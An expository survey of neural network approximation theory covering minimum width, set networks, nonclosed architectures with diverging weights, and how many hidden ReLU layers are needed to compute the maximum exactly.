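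Rounding is discontinuous, so a ReLU network can round correctly only outside thin strips around the jumps. Inside the strips, the code, and therefore the output, can be wrong by a large amount. The strips have negligible volume, so the method still works in the mean distance. If some neurons use a step activation instead of ReLU, the network can round exactly, and Park and colleagues obtain a uniform approximation with width max{dₓ + 1, d_y}.

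| Distance and domain | Smallest width for ReLU | 1 input, 2 outputs | 2 inputs, 1 output | 2 inputs, 2 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, unit cube | max{dₓ, d_y, 2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean distance, all of space | max{dₓ + 1, d_y} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform distance, unit cube | no general formula known | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Kim and colleagues proved the formula for the cube, and Park and colleagues proved the one for all of space. On all of space, the targets are functions whose L^p distance from zero is finite. A ReLU network at a finite distance from such a target must be exactly zero outside some bounded region, which is not required on the cube. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula for the cube to tanh, sine and every other analytic activation that is not affine. With one input and one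 output, width 1 might be enough for some non-monotone activations.

The 4 in the table comes from *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* (2023). Its target function wraps a closed loop twice around itself, as squaring does to the complex numbers of size 1. Suppose a network of width 3 came close to this target. Its last hidden layer would give three numbers, which we can arrange so that two are the outputs and the third is free. The proof uses a closed curve of inputs whose outputs lie exactly on the target loop. Plotting the third number as height gives a closed curve that winds twice around a cylinder. Such a curve must cross itself, which an injective network does not allow, so width 3 is not enough.

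Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, extended this argument to higher dimensions. They proved that the uniform minimum width for ReLU networks with dₓ inputs and d_y outputs is exactly dₓ + d_y if dₓ is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and d_y is at most dₓ. They do not expect this formula to hold for every dₓ and every d_y up to dₓ, though they have no counterexample. The formula fails if dₓ is at least 2 and d_y is more than 2dₓ.

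Most other cases are open. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, settled one for ELU and SELU, two relatives of ReLU. They proved that the minimum width for uniform approximation is 2dₓ + 1 when there are exactly twice as many outputs as inputs. For leaky ReLU, Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, reduced the question to topology. They showed that the minimum width equals the smallest dimension in which smooth invertible maps, with a linear map before and after, can approximate every continuous target, and nobody has a general formula for that dimension.

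### Networks that read sets

Some networks take a set of numbers as input, so the order of the numbers should not affect the output. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues introduced an architecture for this purpose in *Deep Sets* (2017):

h(x₁, …, x_M) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_M))

The network φ turns each element into a code of N numbers, and the network ρ computes the output from the sum of the codes. The elements lie between 0 and 1, repeats are allowed, and φ and ρ can be as large as we like. How large must N be for sets of M elements?

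A code of M numbers is enough, because the sums of the powers x, x², …, xᴹ determine the set. For 0.3 and 0.8, the sums are 1.1 and 0.73. These sums give the product, (1.1² − 0.73)/2 = 0.24, and only 0.3 and 0.8 have sum 1.1 and product 0.24. Any continuous function of the set is therefore a continuous function of the summed code, and ordinary networks can approximate both φ and ρ.

In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019), Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues proved that shorter codes are not enough for exact representation, even if φ and ρ can be any continuous functions. Their example is the maximum. If the summed code determines the largest element, then subtracting that element's code and adding the code of 0 gives the summed code of the set with its largest element replaced by 0, which determines the second-largest element. Repeating this recovers the whole set. The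 sum would therefore be a continuous injective map from an M-dimensional region into N-dimensional space, which is impossible if N is less than M.

This argument relies on injectivity, but a limit of injective functions need not be injective. A code of one number is enough to approximate the maximum. With φ(x) = eᵗˣ and ρ(s) = (ln s)/t, the output is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (ln M)/t for M elements. For ten elements and a tolerance of 0.01, t = 231 is enough, though the codes then reach about 10¹⁰⁰.

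Other targets cannot even be approximated when the code is too short. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues proved in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2022) that if the code is even one number too short, Deep Sets cannot achieve a smaller uniform error than a constant function on some CPWL targets.

The target |x − y| is an example for sets of two elements and a code of one number. Because φ is continuous, some z between 0 and 1 has φ(z) equal to the average of φ(0) and φ(1). The sets {0, 1} and {z, z} then have the same summed code, so the network gives the same output for both. But the target is 1 for {0, 1} and 0 for {z, z}, so the error is at least ½ on one of them, which is also the largest error of the constant function ½.

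With three elements and a code of two numbers, there are always z₁ ≤ z₂ such that {0, z₂, z₂} and {z₁, z₁, 1} have the same summed code. (This follows from a theorem of Hobby and Rice.) The target "largest minus middle plus smallest" is 0 for {0, z₂, z₂} and 1 for {z₁, z₁, 1}, so the error is again at least ½. The pattern continues: for M elements and any code shorter than M, the target

largest − second largest + third largest − …

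has a uniform distance of at least ½ from every network in the class. If sets can have any number of elements, no fixed code length is enough for all continuous targets.

In the mean distance, one number is enough to approximate every continuous target for every fixed M. For sets of three elements, for example, we can divide [0, 1] into ten bins, numbered 0 to 9, and set φ(x) = 4ᵏ when x is in bin k. The base-4 digits of the sum of the codes are then the numbers of elements in each bin. This φ has jumps, so a continuous network must differ from it in thin strips between the bins. As with Park and colleagues' rounding, the output can be badly wrong for sets with an element in one of the strips, but we can make the total volume of those sets as small as we like.

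## Networks of fixed size: limits reached only with growing weights

The universal approximation theorem lets the width depend on the tolerance. But even a network with a fixed number of neurons can come arbitrarily close to functions that it cannot compute. A single softplus neuron with input weight k and output weight 1/k is enough for an example:

fₖ(x) = ln(1 + e^(kx))/k

This function exceeds ReLU(x) by ln(1 + e^(−k|x|))/k. On the whole real line, the gap is largest at x = 0, where it equals (ln 2)/k, or about 0.07 for k = 10 and 0.0007 for k = 1000. No softplus network equals ReLU around 0, because softplus networks are analytic and ReLU has a corner there.

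The architecture has four adjustable numbers (two weights, a bias and an output constant), and the approximation improves only because the input weight grows. Some weight or bias must grow in every such example, because networks of one architecture with bounded weights and biases form a compact set of functions.

### Two cubic neurons and the function x²y

With the activation t³ we can check everything by hand. Take two inputs, x and y, and a hidden layer of two neurons:

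((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

As ε approaches 0, the last two terms vanish and the network approaches x²y. For x and y between −1 and 1, the largest error is ε + ε²/3, at (1, 1).

| ε | Output weights ±1/(3ε) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.1033 |
| 0.01 | 33.3 | 0.010033 |
| 0.001 | 333 | 0.0010003 |

The output is a small difference between two large numbers. At (1, 1) with ε = 0.01, the two neurons contribute 34.3434 and −33.3333, which add up to 1.0100.

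No two cubic neurons give x²y exactly. Suppose that some did, on the square. Both sides are polynomials, so they would agree everywhere, and so would their terms of degree three. The biases affect only the lower terms. Every real output weight has a real cube root, which we can move inside the cube, so we would have

x²y = u³ + v³, where u and v are each a multiple of x plus a multiple of y.

But u³ + v³ is zero exactly where u = −v, which is either one line through the origin or the whole plane. The function x²y is zero on exactly two lines, the x-axis and the y-axis.

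Complex weights would not help. If u and v are not multiples of each other, u³ + v³ has three different linear factors, whereas x²y has the factor x twice. Otherwise, the sum is a single cube, which x²y is not.

Three cubic neurons are enough:

x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³)/6

No weight here exceeds 1, so one more neuron removes the need for large weights altogether.

The same thing happens with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple product terms that add up to it. For example, the 2 × 2 × 2 array of coefficients of x²y has rank 3 but is a limit of tensors of rank 2. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019) compare neural networks with tensors for this reason in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, though they find the geometry of networks more subtle.

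### Which fixed architectures are closed

Petersen and colleagues proved that the set of functions that a fixed architecture can represent is not closed in the mean distance, for every activation in common use and at every depth. Two neurons in the last hidden layer are enough for this to hold, or one if the activation is bounded. The networks can produce steeper and steeper ramps that converge to a jump, which lies outside the set.

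A function with a jump cannot be a uniform limit of continuous functions, so examples for the uniform distance must be continuous. Petersen and colleagues found such examples for all the activations they considered except ReLU and its leaky variants. Here are three simple cases.

| Activation | Network | Limit | Largest error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | ln(1 + eⁿˣ)/n | ReLU(x) | (ln 2)/n |
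| Squared ReLU | n·ReLU(x + 1/n)² − n·ReLU(x)² | 2·ReLU(x) | 1/n |
| Tanh | n·tanh(x/n) | x | at most 1/(3n²) |

The squared-ReLU network is a difference quotient, so it approaches the derivative of the activation. That derivative has a corner at 0, and squared-ReLU networks have no corners, so none of them can represent it exactly. The same method works for any activation that has a continuous derivative but is not infinitely differentiable.

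For ReLU, the corresponding network n·ReLU(x + 1/n) − n·ReLU(x) is a ramp that steepens as n grows, so it does not converge uniformly. Petersen and colleagues proved that classes of ReLU networks with one hidden layer are closed in the uniform distance on a cube, and conjectured in 2018 that classes of deeper ReLU networks are too.

They also suggested that the stricter Sobolev distances might make other classes closed. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, showed that this often fails. For tanh, the classes are not closed no matter how many derivatives the distance includes. One example is the sequence n·tanh(x/n), whose slope converges to 1 and whose higher derivatives converge to 0, matching the derivatives of its limit, x.

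### Targets without a best approximation

A best approximation to f is a network in the class whose error is the smallest possible. If f is outside the class but in its closure, no best approximation exists, because networks in the class can have errors arbitrarily close to zero, but only f itself has error zero.

A target can also lack a best approximation when the infimum of the errors, τ, is positive. Whether τ is zero or positive, the weights must diverge along every sequence of networks whose errors approach τ. If they did not, infinitely many of the networks would have all their weights below some bound C in absolute value, and by compactness a subsequence of these would converge to a network in the class. That network would have error τ, so it would be a best approximation, which contradicts the assumption that none exists.

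In 1990, Girosi and Poggio showed that a function may have no best approximation among one-hidden-layer networks with the logistic activation, because the classes of these networks are not closed. They expected the classes not to be closed for any other nonlinear activation either. Petersen and colleagues point out two exceptions: ReLU, by their own theorem, and the activation that jumps from 0 to 1. For the latter, other researchers had proved that a best approximation always exists, though more than one network can be best.

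Engineers usually minimize an average error on data, such as the average squared error over N random examples, rather than the distance to a known function. Let f(x) be the average output that the data source gives at input x, and suppose that f has no best approximation in the mean distance for p = 2, with inputs weighted by how often they occur. Petersen and colleagues prove that if training gets ever closer to the smallest possible error as N grows, then for every bound C, the probability that all the weights stay below C goes to zero. The assumption on f holds, for example, when the networks are continuous and the source labels inputs 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, without noise.

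Weights can diverge even when the limit is in the class. The rescaled three-neuron tent g(n²x)/n has height 1/n and slope 2n. As n grows, it converges uniformly to the zero function, which the architecture represents with all its weights equal to zero. But if no weight exceeds C in absolute value, a network with three ReLU neurons in one hidden layer has slope at most 3C², so C must be at least √(2n/3). Petersen and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of activations. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function even though no choice of weights for one is close to any choice for the other.

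### Six data points with no best fit

A ReLU network with enough neurons can fit any outputs on a finite data set exactly. If the width is fixed and too small for that, there may be no best setting of the weights. Lim and colleagues give an example with six data points and a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and two outputs.

For inputs (x, y), they let the hidden neurons compute

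p = ReLU(−x + (2k + 1)y) and q = ReLU(x + (k − 1)y)

and return p − 2q and q/k as the two outputs.

| Input | Desired output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1/k) |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 2/k) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The sum of squared errors is 5/k², which goes to zero as k grows, but an exact fit is impossible. The desired outputs (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) do not lie on one line, so the map from the hidden layer to the outputs would have to be invertible. The first five desired outputs lie on a line, with gaps in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 2. The hidden layer's values at those five inputs would then also lie on a line with gaps in the same ratio, so at least one neuron would take five different values with gaps in that ratio.

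The five inputs are equally spaced, so the weighted sums entering this neuron are too. ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero. Since the five results all differ, ReLU changed at most one sum, either the first or the last. At least three of the four gaps between the results must therefore be equal, which contradicts the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 2.

As k grows, the first output of these networks approaches 3y − 3x at every point above the x-axis and 0 at every point below it, so away from the data the networks do not converge to a continuous function.

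For tanh, a best fit can fail to exist even when the data are not specially chosen. Consider one tanh neuron and the data points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The network's output either never decreases or never increases, so the closest possible values are 0, 1½ and 1½, with a total squared error of ½. The function ¾ + ¾·tanh(k(x − ½)) approaches these values as k grows, but no choice of weights reaches them, because the output of a tanh neuron is either strictly monotone or constant. The same argument holds if the three desired outputs change slightly. If these outputs are random with a density that is positive near 0, 2 and 1, there is therefore a positive probability that no best fit exists. Lim and colleagues left open whether this can also happen with ReLU.

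### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

In October 2026, Lindsey disproved the conjecture on deeper ReLU networks in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*. Lindsey also showed that the positive result for networks with one hidden layer and one output, previously known on cubes, holds on the whole input space.

On the whole space, two ReLU networks with different slopes far from the origin are infinitely far apart in the uniform distance. Lindsey therefore divides the gap at each input x by 1 + |x| before taking the largest value. The choice of distance matters because the class of single ReLU neurons would not be closed under convergence on every bounded interval. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + m) − m equals x for all x ≥ −m, so it converges to x on every bounded interval as m grows, but no single ReLU neuron computes x on the whole line. In Lindsey's distance, the gap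 between this neuron and x is 1 for every m, so the neuron does not converge to x.

The proof that these classes are closed relies on counting bends. With two inputs, each neuron can bend the graph along one line. As a sequence converges, the bends of several neurons can merge or cancel, and some can move off to infinity, but no new ones appear. Dereich and Kassing had shown that a function with q such bends needs q, q + 1 or q + 2 neurons, depending on its linear part. If two neurons remain after one is assigned to each bend of the limit, they can represent any linear part, since w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x). If fewer remain, Lindsey shows that the available neurons can still represent the limit's linear part.

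### A two-layer ReLU class that is not closed

Lindsey's counterexample has two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(y), u₃ = ReLU(x + y).

From these we form three weighted sums:

- g = u₁ + u₂ − u₃
- h₁ = −4u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃
- h₂ = −2u₁ + 4u₂

The network is

f_M = ReLU(M·g + h₁) − ReLU(M·g + h₂),

where M is a large number. If x and y have the same sign, g is zero. If they have opposite signs, g is the smaller of |x| and |y|, so it is positive.

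| (x, y) | g | h₁ | h₂ | Second-layer neurons, M = 1000 | f_M | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (5, 3) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 and 2 | −2 | −2 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | −5 | −4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1004 and 1008 | −4 | −4 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −4 | −2 | 996 and 998 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, −0.002) | 0.002 | −2.004 | −2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

Where g is positive, a large enough M turns both neurons on, the two copies of M·g cancel, and h₁ − h₂ remains. Where g is zero, M has no effect and the output is ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). The limit, which we call L, therefore equals ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) in two quarters of the plane and h₁ − h₂ in the other two. L is continuous because the coefficients make the two formulas agree on the axes.

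For finite M, the network is wrong only in a thin wedge just below the positive x-axis, where g is too small for M·g to turn both neurons on. At distance r from the origin, the error is at most 4r/(M − 2), so the network converges uniformly on every bounded set as M grows.

We can also write the network as M·ReLU(g + h₁/M) − M·ReLU(g + h₂/M). Both neurons converge to g, while the output weights M and −M magnify the shrinking difference between them, just as both neurons in the x²y example converge to x³. Lindsey proves that this kind of cancellation occurs whenever a sequence from a fixed ReLU architecture with one output converges, in the weighted distance, to a function outside the class. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c, we can move large factors from the hidden layers into the output weights. A subsequence of the last hidden layer's outputs then converges. If the output weights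 stayed bounded, the architecture would contain the limit. The output weights must therefore diverge, and their large contributions must cancel.

Such cancellation can also produce a function that the class already contains. For example, with u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), the expression M·ReLU(u + v/M) − M·ReLU(u) equals v for every M, but a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each can also compute v with small weights. To disprove the conjecture, Lindsey therefore still had to show that no network of the given architecture computes L.

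### Why the architecture does not contain L

L consists of eight flat pieces that meet at the origin:

| Piece | L |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ x/2 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0, x/2 ≤ y ≤ 2x/3 | 2x − 4y |
| x ≥ 0, y ≥ 2x/3 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y ≥ −x | 2x − y |
| x ≤ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ −x | −3y |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0, y ≤ −x | −2x |
| x ≥ 0, −x ≤ y ≤ 0 | 2y |

It bends along three entire lines (x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0) and along two rays inside the upper right quadrant (y = x/2 and y = 2x/3).

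Suppose some network with hidden widths 3 and 2 computes L, and all its biases are zero. Each first-layer neuron then switches between on and off along a line through the origin. Suppose none of them switches along one of the three full lines, say x + y = 0. Every first-layer neuron that is on near one half of this line is off near the other half. Since there are only three neurons, one of the halves has at most one neuron on near it. The second layer then receives at most one positive number there, and without biases it can only multiply that number by constants. The network would therefore be linear near that half of the line, but L bends there.

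The three first-layer neurons must therefore switch along exactly the three full lines. None of these lines enters the interior of the upper right quadrant, so both second-layer neurons receive linear functions there, and each produces one of the two remaining bends. Between the positive x-axis and the ray y = x/2, L is zero. Both second-layer neurons must be off there, because one alone would make the output nonzero, and two could cancel only if they switched along the same ray. On the positive x-axis their weighted sums are strictly negative, so by continuity they remain off slightly below it. The network's output there is zero, but L equals 2y.

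With biases, a network can also contain neurons with a positive bias, which are on throughout a small region around the origin and act as linear functions there. Lindsey rules out networks with such neurons by comparing the slopes of L on neighbouring pieces. The argument needs only a small disc around the point where the pieces meet, and we can move that point anywhere by changing the biases. Therefore, on any compact set that contains a disc, the class is not closed in the uniform distance, and a shifted copy of L has no best approximation in the class.

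Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found this sequence in a search that Lindsey directed. Lindsey had identified the architecture as promising and explained to the model how diverging output weights can magnify a shrinking difference. The model searched for more than an hour and returned the example with an explanation of why it works. Lindsey checked the proofs.

### Continuous limits are still piecewise linear

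L is outside the class but is still CPWL. Lindsey proves that every continuous limit of networks with one fixed ReLU architecture is CPWL. The counterexample has five hidden neurons, each either on or off at a given input, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The inputs that produce a given combination form a convex set on which the network is affine. Each function in the sequence therefore needs at most 32 convex pieces.

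Lindsey's theorem shows that the limit also needs at most 32 pieces, even if the functions converge only pointwise. If 32 pieces were not enough, they would already fail on some finite set of points. But a finite set can be divided into 32 groups in only finitely many ways, so one division works for infinitely many functions in the sequence. The equations that make these functions affine on each group also hold in the limit, so 32 pieces are enough for the limit on that set.

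A larger ReLU network can therefore represent each new continuous limit exactly, and x² is not one of these limits. Two hidden layers can represent L if they are wide enough.

### What a bound on the weights restores and costs

If we allow only weights and biases of size at most C, the class is compact, so it is closed and every target has a best approximation in it. For ReLU networks on a bounded domain, Petersen and colleagues show that the class is closed if the weights are bounded, even if the biases are not. A minimum is also guaranteed to exist if we add to the training error a penalty that grows without limit as the weights and biases grow.

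When the weights are bounded, the networks can no longer come arbitrarily close to the functions that the class could previously approach but not represent. One softplus neuron whose weights are at most C has a second derivative of at most C³/4. Comparing its values at −t, 0 and t with those of ReLU, for t = 2/C³, shows that its error is at least 1/(4C³). With C = 10, the neuron's error on [−1, 1] is at least 0.00025.

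How much a bound on the weights restricts a network depends on how large factors are distributed between the layers. A cubic neuron c·t³ equals (c/λ³)·(λt)³, so we can divide a large output weight between the two layers. For an error of 0.0001, the x²y network has output weights of about 3,333, but after rebalancing no weight exceeds 7.6. The largest weight still diverges as the error goes to zero, but very slowly.

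Rebalancing does not prevent rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number near 1 can have a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the x²y network magnifies this by 1/(3ε). Making ε smaller reduces the approximation error but increases the effect of rounding. The two are about equal at ε = 0.00014, where the total error is roughly 0.0003. If ε is smaller still, the larger weights make the result worse, a problem the three-neuron formula does not have.

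Mahan and colleagues looked for growing weights in actual training. They trained networks with ten hidden neurons to fit 100 randomly generated CPWL functions on [−5, 5], penalizing errors in both values and slopes. The activation was ELU, which equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t. ELU networks compute functions without corners, so they cannot equal a function that has one, but ELU(kx)/k stays within 1/k of ReLU(x). On average over the 100 runs, the error fell quickly, while the size of the weights rose quickly at first and then at a fairly steady rate. They saw the same pattern in 100 runs that trained logistic networks with two inputs to return the first input unchanged.

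They also measured the rate for the softsign activation function, t/(1 + |t|). Two softsign neurons can approximate softsign's derivative by a difference quotient, and Mahan and colleagues prove that the error of this construction is at most a constant divided by the size of the weights. The trained networks did not follow the construction, but their error in the mean distance (p = 2) was still roughly inversely proportional to the size of their weights.

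A finite training run cannot show that weights diverge, and weights often grow during training for other reasons. All the targets in these experiments were outside the class, so we cannot tell how much the weights would have grown for a target the network could represent. The softsign result is stronger evidence because the error and the weights followed the predicted relationship.

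## How much depth exact computation needs, and what an error tolerance changes

With no limit on layer width, a ReLU network needs only one hidden layer to approximate any continuous function on a compact set. Some continuous piecewise linear (CPWL) functions need a second hidden layer to be computed exactly, and two are enough for all of them. Nobody could prove that two are enough until October 2026, and the leading conjecture, from 2021, was that the number of layers has to grow with the number of inputs.

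Almost all the work on this question concerns one function, the maximum of n numbers.

### The maximum as the test case

For two numbers, one hidden layer is enough:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

The network also has to carry a through the hidden layer, which it can do using a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), so it needs three neurons in total. For a longer list, the network can compare numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each round takes one hidden layer and halves the number of candidates, so this binary tree needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers for n numbers, which is log₂ n rounded up. That means two layers for four numbers, three for five to eight, and ten for a thousand.

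The maximum matters so much because of Wang and Sun's theorem that every CPWL function of n inputs is a signed sum of maxima of n + 1 affine functions. For example, the function that returns the smaller of x and y when both are positive, and 0 otherwise, is

max(0, x) + max(0, y) − max(0, x, y).

At x = 3 and y = 5 this gives 3 + 5 − 5 = 3, and at x = −1 and y = 5 it gives 0 + 5 − 5 = 0.

The affine functions need no extra hidden layer, because every neuron already starts by taking a weighted sum, and one network can compute all the maxima in parallel. So if H hidden layers can compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, H hidden layers can also compute every CPWL function of n inputs.

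One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, as Mukherjee and Basu showed in 2017. It is enough to look at max(0, x, y), whose graph bends along three rays from the origin. On the negative y-axis, for instance, 0 and x tie for the largest value. A single ReLU neuron bends the graph along an entire line, by the same amount all the way along. Several neurons can share a line, and their bends can add up or cancel, but the total is still the same along the whole line. A bend on the negative y-axis would therefore continue up the positive y-axis, where max(0, x, y) equals y and has no bend. (Safran noticed that the original proof overlooked neurons that share a line, and supplied a complete one.)

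### The conjecture that depth must grow

In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can compute the maximum of n numbers with fewer hidden layers than the binary tree, which uses ⌈log₂ n⌉. Two years later Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved this for networks whose weights are all integers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the result to weights that are fractions. If p is a prime number that divides none of the denominators, the network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers. Integers have denominator 1, so p = 2 gives the original bound. Decimal fractions such as 0.37 have denominators with no prime factors other than 2 and 5, so p = 3 gives a bound of ⌈log₃ n⌉.

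With arbitrary real weights, though, nobody had found a CPWL function that needed even three hidden layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved the conjecture by building a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tree uses three.

In July 2026 Rueß, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, went from five numbers to twelve. Their building blocks are functions such as

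max{ max(x₁, x₄) + max(x₂, x₃), max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₅) }.

The first hidden layer computes the maxima of pairs, and the second finds the larger of the two sums. Any weighted sum of blocks is also a network with two hidden layers, so the task is to find a weighted sum that equals the maximum everywhere.

The order of the inputs does not affect the maximum. Rueß and colleagues therefore average each block over all reorderings of the inputs and check only inputs that are already sorted, with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. There the maximum of a pair is simply the input with the larger index, so the block above becomes

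max{x₄ + x₃, x₂ + x₅} = x₃ + x₄ + ReLU(x₂ + x₅ − x₃ − x₄),

and the maximum of all the inputs is xₙ. In the weighted sum, the ReLU terms have to cancel and the remaining terms have to add up to xₙ. This gives a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions. The exactness is essential. A solution with errors of 10⁻¹² would only be a good approximation to the maximum on bounded inputs, and one hidden layer can already provide that.

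Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found similar formulas for five to eight numbers. Their system for eight numbers has 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a formula for six numbers that a person can check without a computer. With the inputs arranged around a hexagon, twelve times their maximum equals twice the sum of the maxima of neighbouring pairs, plus or minus the absolute values of 39 combinations of maxima of pairs. The resulting network has hidden layers of 17 and 41 neurons, and all its weights are multiples of 1/6.

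Rueß and colleagues also put their network inside larger ones, so that each extra hidden layer multiplies the number of inputs by six. The table compares how many inputs each method can handle.

| Hidden layers | Binary tree | Built from the maximum of 5 | Built from the maximum of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

The number of layers still grows in every column, but more slowly. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that it need not grow at all, but thought that the techniques of the time probably could not prove anything better than logarithmic growth. Three months later, Brunck and colleagues proved the conjecture.

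### Why two hidden layers are enough

The proof translates functions into shapes. A convex shape P has a support function h_P(x), the largest value of p·x over all points p in P. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has support function max(0, x, y). Similarly, the maximum of n numbers is the support function of a simplex with n corners, which generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron.

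The support function of a line segment is the maximum of two affine functions, so one hidden layer can compute it. Adding support functions corresponds to adding shapes point by point. Segments in different directions add up to a parallelogram or, in higher dimensions, a parallelepiped, so one hidden layer is enough for these too. The support function of a pyramid with a parallelepiped base is the maximum of the support functions of its tip and its base, so it takes one more hidden layer. The question is whether we can make a simplex by adding and subtracting such pyramids.

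Cutting a shape costs no extra depth. If a flat cut divides P into A and B, which share the face C, then

h_P = h_A + h_B − h_C.

Cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at 1 gives max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x. Both sides equal 2x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Leftover pieces of lower dimension, such as C, need no extra depth either. Their support functions are combinations of maxima of fewer than n numbers, and if we work upwards from small n, we already have networks with two hidden layers for those maxima. We therefore only need to match the simplex up to pieces of lower dimension.

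For three numbers, the construction starts with the triangle enlarged by a factor of three. Cutting it along the three lines through its centre that are parallel to its sides gives three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. Each parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so it counts as a leftover. In general, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n and cut it into n copies of the original and other pieces that are all sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

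They then lay overlapping pyramids over the enlarged simplex, counting some positively and some negatively. Most of the pyramids cancel at any given point, leaving a net count of (n − 1)! at every point of every copy of the simplex, with a sign that depends on n. For the triangle, the net count is −2 on each of the three copies and 1 on each parallelogram, so the pyramids add up to −6 times the triangle, apart from leftovers. For n numbers, they add up to n! times the simplex, up to sign, because there are n copies, each counted (n − 1)! times. Dividing by n! leaves the maximum.

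Brunck and colleagues worked out this argument with Claude Opus 5.5, which computed small cases, found the pattern and proposed the pyramids. The model also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The paper contains another proof, developed with OpenAI models, that reconstructs each simplex from its boundary.

### Why the network has to divide

Averkov and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers and rational weights can compute the maximum of n numbers only if every prime p with p² < n divides the denominator of some weight. The required primes are 2 for five numbers, 2 and 3 for ten, and 2, 3, 5 and 7 for a hundred. Rueß and colleagues point out that two hidden layers are enough for ten, eleven or twelve numbers if the weights can be any fractions, but not if they must be finite decimals.

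Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so they cannot store ⅓ exactly. A network with such weights and two hidden layers could not equal the maximum of ten real numbers everywhere, even if all its other arithmetic were perfect. Rounding the weights of an exact network of this depth therefore leaves only an approximation. The binary tree avoids this problem because all its weights are 0, 1 or −1.

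### The price in width

Two hidden layers may have to be extremely wide. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives a more direct construction for the maximum of N numbers, with explicit widths. The first hidden layer has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons, and the width of the second grows roughly like N raised to a multiple of N. These are the widths that the formulas give:

| Numbers | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
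|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 314 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 |
| 6 | 22 | 315,872 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion |

To find the maximum of ten numbers, the binary tree takes four hidden layers and 31 neurons in total. In practice, anyone would use the tree. Zimmermann adds that finding the wide network's weights is computationally intractable for large N.

The number of neurons required could be much lower. For six numbers, Myrisiotis's construction uses 41 neurons in the second hidden layer, compared with 315,872 here. The first hidden layer must have a width of order N², but Zimmermann gives no lower bound for the second that grows with N.

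### Approximating the maximum instead

In *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023), Safran, Reichman and Valiant measure the error by the average squared gap at random inputs. Two hidden layers of at most n(n + 1) neurons then reach any accuracy, and only the weights have to grow. For inputs that are never negative, a simplified version of their network adds up the following term for every i:

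ReLU(xᵢ − α·(sum of ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all other j))

If xᵢ is the largest input, every term in the inner sum is zero and the result is xᵢ. If another input is larger, the inner sum is positive, and a large α makes the total negative, so the outer ReLU returns 0. With inputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and α = 100, the three terms are 0.9, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the maximum.

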